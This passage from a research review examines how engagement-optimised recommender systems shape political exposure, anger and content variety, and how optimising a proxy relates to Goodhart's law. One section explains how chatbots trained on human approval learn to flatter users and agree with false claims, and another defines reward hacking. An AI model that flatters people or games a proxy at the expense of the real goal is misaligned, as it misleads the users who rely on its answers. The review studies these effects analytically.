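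De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, who wrote the tutorial, acknowledge that people may also engage with content that offends or enrages them. If so, engagement training can bring opposing views into a feed. Suppose a left-wing user has a 4% chance of liking a left-wing post and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. Under the weights X published in August 2026, the post scores 0.02 + 0.025, or 0.045. A right-wing post with a 0.5% chance of a like, a 3% chance of an angry reply and a 0.1% chance of being marked "not interested" scores 0.0025 + 0.15 − 0.043, or about 0.109, so it ranks higher. If the chance of "not interested" rises to 0.3%, its score falls to about 0.023 and the left-wing post ranks higher.

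A recommender trained for engagement might show a left-wing user a right-wing post because it is likely to start an argument, not because it explains the other side well. A measure that counts posts from each party would record this as greater variety, even if the user learned little about what most opponents think.

Contact with opposing views may not draw people towards them, although the simple model assumes it does. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, describes an experiment by Bail and colleagues (2018) in which a bot reshared content from the other political side to Twitter users. Conservatives' political positions could become more extreme after they saw it. The model would need a negative value of *a* to represent this reaction, and adding opposing content to recommendations, the usual remedy, could then increase polarisation.

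### What ranking does to political exposure

Researchers can test the effect of ranking by switching some people to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. These people keep the friends and accounts they already chose, so the test helps separate the algorithm's influence from that of their own choices.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) compared a chronological feed with the usual ranking on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. On Facebook, people with the chronological feed saw more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. This supports part of Pariser's claim, since the usual ranking showed people less of this content.

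With the chronological feed, people saw more political content on both platforms but also more content from untrustworthy sources. They spent much less time there, so a company that trained for engagement would have had a reason to keep the ranked feed.

The results on X were different. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active US users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The main sample had 4,965 people. Some also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in each feed. The table gives the share of political posts that were conservative.

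| Users | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 5.4% | 9.3% |
| Republicans and independents | 52.4% | 54.2% |

X's algorithm showed both Democrats and Republicans a larger share of conservative posts. For Democrats, that share was still below 10%, but filter bubbles alone would have reduced it. The algorithm also promoted posts by political activists from each group's own side more strongly, which fits the filter-bubble claim better.

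In the chronological feed, which contained only posts from followed accounts, the conservative share differed by 47 percentage points between the two groups. Switching to the algorithmic feed changed that share by about four points for Democrats and two for the others. This supports the reply that people's own choices matter more than the algorithm.

But the algorithm influenced those choices. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially conservative activists. At the end of the experiment, Gauthier and colleagues compared what people's chronological feeds would contain, and the share of posts from conservative accounts was nine percentage points higher for those who had switched than for those who had not. An audit that treated the accounts people follow as their own choice would miss this effect.

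The experiment also shows that a feed's mix of topics can change far more than its mix of viewpoints. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% of the chronological feed to 11.3% of the algorithmic one, while posts from entertainment accounts rose from 42.4% to 51.6%. The balance between left and right changed far less.

The test compared two complete feeds, so it cannot show how much of the conservative tilt came from engagement training and how much from the other rules X used. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, which is consistent with ranking by engagement. But Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may also depend on the platform owner's preferences.

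### Whether a change in exposure changes attitudes

The experiments on Meta's platforms give less support to Pariser's second claim, about the effect on society. Guess and colleagues found that three months of chronological feeds did not significantly change political knowledge, disagreement over issues or affective polarisation, which is the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one.

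Nyhan and colleagues tested the filter-bubble explanation more directly by showing people on Facebook less content from like-minded sources. This did not produce the predicted fall in polarised or extreme attitudes. Another Facebook experiment removed most reshared posts for three months. According to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, people saw much less political news and knew less about the news, but their political attitudes did not change significantly.

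One possible reason is that these experiments changed feeds that people had already used for years. The X study included people who had been using the chronological feed, so it could also measure the effect of turning the algorithm on. Their views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined measure. Turning the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect.

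Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm, so turning it off doesn't undo its influence. This could also explain the results on Facebook and Instagram. However, people on X had chosen their original feed, so those who chose the chronological one may have reacted differently for other reasons. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the difference, but unrecorded traits could still contribute to it.

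Neither switch changed affective polarisation. The shift in policy views seemed to come from Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly changed, even though the algorithm gave them the larger increase in opposing content. The sample was too small to test this difference reliably.

Experiments with simulated feeds have not settled the question either. Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a video site built to resemble YouTube, and reported that short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendations had limited effects on polarisation. Years of using a real site may have a different effect.

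### Adding other views, or removing hostility

More recent experiments changed the ranking instead of switching it off. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. They re-ranked these posts in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, without aiming to change the balance between parties. Moving the posts down made people's feelings about the two parties less polarised, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

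A test on the social network Bluesky used the word "diversified" in a similarly limited sense. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, 2,000 US partisans spent eight weeks with an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified extremity" feed, which gave less weight to politically extreme users. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that the redesign did not harm people's overall experience. It broadened the range of political intensity in the feed, which is different from giving each party equal space.

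Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, compared several such changes over a longer period. A browser extension altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 desktop users around the 2024 US election, in a study that ran for six months. A control group kept each platform's normal ranking, and the other participants received one of five alternatives:

- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
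- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones in which people or organisations took positions usually associated with the other side.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
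- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 credible, politically varied news sources, up to 15% of the feed.

The gap between how people felt about their own party and the other party fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, averaged over the five alternatives. People felt warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. The researchers' overall index of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small effect.

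Two of the alternatives produced statistically significant reductions in the index when tested separately. "Add News", which added politically varied sources, lowered it by 0.044 standard deviations. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" lowered it by 0.042 and only changed the order of existing posts, so the improvement did not require a wider range of sources.

Add News and Challenging Stereotypes both led people to report worse experiences on the platforms. Add News also did not measurably improve people's knowledge of the news. Stray and colleagues suggest that people may find negative news or challenges to their beliefs unpleasant, or may miss the posts that the system removed.

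Across the five alternatives, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. X's existing ranking therefore did not maximize these users' active time.

However, Diverse Approval, the alternative designed most directly around cross-party appeal, was the only one that reduced time spent on X, so the increase there doesn't show that this appeal was good for engagement. A system trained on active time would have had reason to adopt some of the other changes, but not Diverse Approval.

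## When optimising a proxy brings unspecified benefits or harms

A recommender system may produce a more varied selection of films when it ranks them by expected plays, or an angrier feed when it ranks posts by expected replies, without being told to do either. Whether people should welcome such a side effect, and whether it will last as the system improves, depends on how it relates to the measure the system optimises.

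### Where an engagement optimiser stops

Let d be the variety of a slate, from 0 (near-duplicates) to 1 (the most variety the catalogue allows). Let E(d) be the most engagement a slate with that much variety can get, and V(d) its value to the user. A system trained on engagement adds variety as long as E rises and stops where E peaks, regardless of V.

Suppose the two curves are

E(d) = 50 + 40d − 50d²

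V(d) = 50 + 60d − 50d²

| Variety | Engagement | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 56 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 58 | 66 |
| 0.6 | 56 | 68 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 66 |

Engagement peaks at 0.4 and value at 0.6. If the company starts with uniform slates, training moves the feed to 0.4 and raises its value from 50 to 66. The user gets almost nine tenths of the possible gain without the company aiming for it, but training stops before value peaks. If the company starts with a feed at 0.7, the same training lowers the value from 67.5 to 66. The final feed is the same in both cases, so whether engagement training helps or harms the user depends on the starting point.

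A little extra variety would reduce engagement only slightly here, because engagement hardly changes near its peak. Raising variety from 0.4 to 0.45 lowers engagement by 0.125 units and adds 0.875 units of value. A company that judged a diversity rule only by its effect on engagement would reject this change.

Value can also peak at a lower level of variety than engagement does. Someone who is learning to cook may want mostly cooking videos, so that V(d) = 50 + 20d − 50d². Value then peaks at d = 0.2 and falls back to 50 by d = 0.4. The system gives this person too much variety, and they end up no better off than with a uniform feed.

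### Which side effects survive stronger optimisation

Some side effects of optimising a proxy are necessary for the best score. Chen and Karger's rule, for example, maximises the chance that a slate contains at least one useful page. The best slate for "Trojan horse" therefore has to cover both meanings, and a more thorough search for good slates won't remove that variety. Other side effects have accompanied good scores in the past but aren't necessary for them. A service that has run out of good romance films may recommend action films, but that variety disappears once it buys more romance films.

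Past data can make the two look the same. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula that helps explain why. They study language models, but the mathematics also applies to slates. Suppose a system generates N candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score. The frequency of any feature g then changes by

change = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Here U is the share of candidates that score no higher than the given one, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the feature tends to occur in candidates with a large U^(N−1). Candidates with middling scores affect the covariance when N is small, but when N is large, U^(N−1) is close to zero for all but the highest-scoring candidates, so only the features of those few matter.

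For example, suppose half of all candidate slates are varied and score 6. Another 45% are uniform and score 4. The last 5% are uniform slates on a subject the user can't resist, and they score 9. Varied slates then average 6, and uniform slates average 4.5.

| Candidates per choice | Share of chosen slates that are varied |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 50 | 8% |

A team that tested the system with three candidates would conclude that optimisation increases variety, but with 50 candidates, variety almost disappears. If the top 5% had also been varied, the share of varied content would have approached 100%.

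Even when a system's objective requires varied results, the variety lasts only as long as the reason for it. For example, a search system may need to cover several meanings of an ambiguous query, but it can stop doing so once it learns which meaning the searcher wants.

In reward hacking, a system does well on a proxy at the expense of the real goal. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines this as happening when the proxy is correlated with the goal under some existing policy, such as ordinary human driving, but optimising the proxy leads to a worse result on the goal than that policy achieved. In the paper's traffic example, higher average speeds normally go with shorter commutes, but a system that optimised average speed did worse on the real goal than typical human drivers.

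### Goodhart's law

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his 1975 remark that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the law and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

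*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four ways a proxy can fail, as distinguished by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The examples below apply them to recommenders.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy differs from the goal, so the highest scores partly reflect the difference | Some videos have long viewing times because people left them running |
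| Extremal | The relationship changes at extreme values | More viewing goes with more enjoyment at one hour a day, but not at six |
| Causal | The proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising one doesn't raise the other | Music lovers listen widely and keep their subscriptions, but pushing variety on other people doesn't make them stay |
| Adversarial | People game the proxy | Creators learn that replies count and write posts that start arguments |

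El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether optimising a proxy backfires depends on the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal, and especially on how often that discrepancy is extreme. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

Suppose the value of videos to a viewer runs from 0 to 10, and a service ranks them by a score meant to track that value. If every score is within 1 point of the true value, the top-ranked video is at most 2 points less valuable than the best one. But if a misleading title adds 50 points to the score of a worthless video, that video ranks first. Such extreme scores are probably more likely with viewing time than with clicks, because someone can spend hours on one video.

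### When the objective omits diversity

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model what happens when a system's objective includes only some of the things people value. They represent everything people value as attributes of the world, and people are better off when any attribute increases. The attributes compete for a limited resource, so once it is fully used, raising one means lowering another.

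If such a system settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one in the objective, so it wouldn't have reached its best state.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result, that people's wellbeing can fall below any given level, under two further assumptions. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and continuing to push the world in any direction must eventually become impossible or undesirable. The second assumption typically holds when each further increase in an attribute is less valuable, or harder to achieve, than the last.

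Their example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity take a lot of resources to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and quality in the objective.

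Suppose the feed starts with revenue and quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and quality, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. A company that checked at that point would conclude that its proxy worked well. But the system keeps shifting resources until revenue and quality are at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, for a total of about 14.1.

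Variety can escape this result because it doesn't always compete with engagement. In the example with E and V, reducing variety from 0.4 to 0.2 frees no resources for engagement and lowers the maximum engagement from 58 to 56. The theorem assumes that the two compete, which is true only beyond the peak of E. A system that starts at 0.8 will therefore reduce variety, much as the theorem suggests, but will stop at 0.4. Optimising for engagement may not preserve community well-being in this way, or variety of viewpoint if people don't tire of hearing from their own side.

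Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to stop the system from changing the omitted attributes, which for a feed could mean setting a minimum level of diversity. The other is to revise the objective regularly so that it covers the attributes that add the most value for the resources they use. In the recommender example, those are revenue and quality at first. Once all four attributes reach 5, none adds more value for its resources than the others, and the designers should stop. This works only if the system changes the feed slowly enough for people to notice and respond.

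### The cost of showing only popular items

Even a company that cares about long-term engagement may have no reason to show niche content. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) model a service that shows two items at each visit, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items have an average value of 1 for everyone. Niche items are worth a lot, (1 − p)/p, to a small share of users, p, and −1 to everyone else, so their average value across all users is zero. Each item's appeal also varies at random, and the service doesn't know which users like niche items.

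If 1% of users are fans, a niche item is worth 99 to each of them. The results for one visit are as follows.

| | Two popular items | One popular, one niche |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a non-fan picks something | 84% | 76% |
| Chance that a fan picks something | 84% | Almost 100% |
| Average value to a non-fan | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Average value to a fan | 1.86 | 99 |

The mixed slate lowers engagement because a fan can add at most one click per visit, however much they love the item. The extra clicks from the 1% who are fans can't make up for the clicks lost among everyone else. The usual argument for hedging is weak here because fans also like popular items.

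Besbes and colleagues prove that, however far ahead the service plans, showing only popular items maximises engagement if fans of niche items are rare enough. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold from the model's formulas is roughly six fans per 1,000 users. If fans are more common than that, their extra clicks over many visits outweigh the engagement lost in finding them, and training for long-term engagement would favour trying niche items.

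Besbes and colleagues propose an alternative policy that starts by showing one item of each type and switches to two popular items once the user's choices suggest they aren't a fan. When fans are very rare, about 91% of non-fans trigger the switch at their first visit, so the trial is short. The table compares this policy with showing only popular items.

| Discount factor | Engagement | Value to users |
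|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

The engagement curve has peaked while the value curve is still rising steeply. But the size of the gain depends on assuming that the rarer a niche item's fans are, the more they love it. The average rises because a few people gain an enormous amount, while nearly everyone else loses a little. Besbes and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the service didn't know these values in advance and niche tastes came from a smoother distribution. Engagement and value again conflicted when fans were rare enough.

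### When people keep scrolling against their own wishes

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, drop the assumption made so far that a click, though an incomplete measure of value, is at least a sign that the user wanted the item. In their example, a party guest eats a whole bowl of crisps, and a host who takes this as a request for more may be making things worse for the guest.

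In their model, the user has a deliberate side and an impulsive side. The deliberate side enjoys each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to continue with probability q. If the item appeals to the impulsive side, which happens with probability p, the user goes on to the next one regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Let v be the value of an item while the deliberate side is interested, and W the value of spending that time elsewhere. Then

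items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the user stays away altogether. Suppose q is 0.9, v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Moreishness | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 14.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

As a platform makes its content more moreish, a user's sessions get longer until the user suddenly quits. Engagement peaks just before that, as the user's benefit from the platform falls to zero.

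The platform could also have reached 14 items per session by raising q to about 0.93, which would give the user a net value of 7 instead of 1. It can't tell the two cases apart from session length alone. Even a platform that cared only about its users' welfare would have this problem, so changing the business model wouldn't be enough to solve it.

If moreish content is also more enjoyable, engagement and value can rise together up to a point. Suppose v increases from 1.5 to 1.9 as p goes from 0 to 1. Net value then peaks at 6, when p is 0.5, but engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.9, by which point net value has fallen to zero.

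Variety could lengthen sessions by keeping a user's deliberate side interested or by making the next clip harder to resist. If people watch more after a feed becomes more varied, that is therefore weak evidence that they are better off. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms use even small amounts of other data to learn which kind of content they have.

### Anger as a by-product

The best-documented harms involve political posts. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the posts in random order. The table shows how the engagement-based posts differed from the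 most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

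Users slightly preferred the engagement-based selection overall, but they preferred the political posts in the chronological feed. Twitter's tests had found that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the platform. So for political posts, people's engagement didn't match their stated preferences.

The comparison accounts for whom people follow, but the algorithm may have influenced those choices earlier. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats. The ratings capture reactions to single posts, so they don't show that anyone's attitudes changed permanently.

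Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly 20 posts by how much the person wanted to see them. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other political side. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The engagement-based feed therefore supplied some variety of viewpoint along with the anger, and a feed based on stated preferences could reduce both. With only about 20 posts per person to choose from, the test can't show whether people would welcome civil posts from opponents.

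Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for the gap between engagement and stated wishes in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They compared the personal values (such as caring or tradition) of 715 US users of X with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that X's ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own values.

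Likes and reposts went mostly to posts that fitted people's values. The posts people replied to fitted less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X gives them much more weight than likes. People who reply to posts they object to may therefore be causing the system to show them more such posts. The data on individual behaviour came from 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

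The Bluesky experiment gives firmer evidence about engagement ranking itself because the researchers built all three feeds, so no hidden company rule can explain the differences. Northwestern University reports that the engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the 2024 election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. After the election, people also enjoyed Bluesky less with the engagement-based feed than with the feed that gave less weight to extreme users.

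### Language models trained on approval

Chatbot developers face a similar problem when they train on human approval. They usually have people compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Because people may prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot may learn to flatter them, even though nobody asked for flattery.

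*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found a real but small preference for more agreeable answers. In three datasets of human comparisons, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user was right. But for false claims about moral or personal matters, it ranged from −2.3 to +23.4 points across the datasets.

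Training can magnify a small preference. Shapira and colleagues show that, under weak optimisation, agreement with a false claim changes by approximately

β × a × (1 − a) × reward gap

Here β is the strength of optimisation, a is how often the original model agreed, and the reward gap is the average difference in reward between answers that agree and answers that don't. For the same reward gap, a model that agrees half the time changes about 13 times as much as one that agrees 2% of the time. The effect of stronger optimisation depends more on the highest-scoring answers, as in the slate example, so a small average gap doesn't guarantee a small effect.

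The same training can reduce variety. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when groups disagree, a chatbot can give the majority's answer far more often than the majority's share of the population. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, and the original model gives each half the time. Under the standard model of preferences, the trained chatbot's odds of giving A are (60/40)^β, so it gives A 60% of the time if β is 1, 88% if β is 5 and 98% if β is 10.

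A recommender with several slots can serve both groups at once, but a chatbot usually gives one answer, which makes serving both harder. Loss of variety isn't inevitable, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that outputs can be less varied or more varied than they should be, depending on the model and the data.

### What would count as a prediction

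A sceptic could object that almost any change in a feed can be explained afterwards as a side effect of engagement training. Boredom could explain why a feed became more varied, and exposure strengthening people's interests could explain why it became narrower. Both explanations are plausible, but a theory that fits either result doesn't predict which one will occur.

Researchers have to state the engagement measure, the comparison and the predicted direction of the effect before they see the data. They should also state when they expect the effect to disappear or reverse. Chen and Karger met this standard, deriving that one objective would produce less variety and another would produce more, and their tests matched both predictions. The explanation of the sleep-reminder experiment is weaker because the researchers found hidden demand for celebrity videos only after night-time use had risen.

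Milli and colleagues registered five hypotheses before they collected data, and one failed. They had expected the engagement-based feed to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test whether their rankings keep users coming back. Readers did report feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. This failure makes the other four results more convincing, because it shows that the hypotheses could have turned out wrong.

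The Bluesky researchers submitted their plan to Nature for review before running the experiment. To their surprise, people who saw the engagement-based feed underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts.

The conservative shift that Gauthier and colleagues found on X is harder to count as support for a theory of engagement training. Switching to the algorithmic feed did increase engagement, but the theory doesn't predict whether political views should move left or right, because that depends on who uses the platform, what they post and which other rules the company applies.

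The two curves suggest a way to test whether engagement training produces variety because variety raises engagement. A company could randomly assign people to feeds with different fixed levels of variety and find the level at which engagement peaks. It could then train a system on the same engagement measure, with full information about the slate and no diversity rule, starting some users with a uniform feed and others with a very varied one. If the explanation is right, both feeds should settle near the peak. FeedRec's simulation with a moderate ideal level of variety gave a similar result, but its simulated users were programmed to have that peak.

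The same theory predicts that variety within a slate will fall if users can enjoy many similar items in a row, or if the model loses the information it needs to detect repetition. Surveying users at each fixed level of variety would help show how its value to them changes and whether the system provided too little or too much. Facebook Marketplace came close to the first half of this test when it searched for the category caps that gave the most engagement, but it reported only users' behaviour and not whether they were better off.
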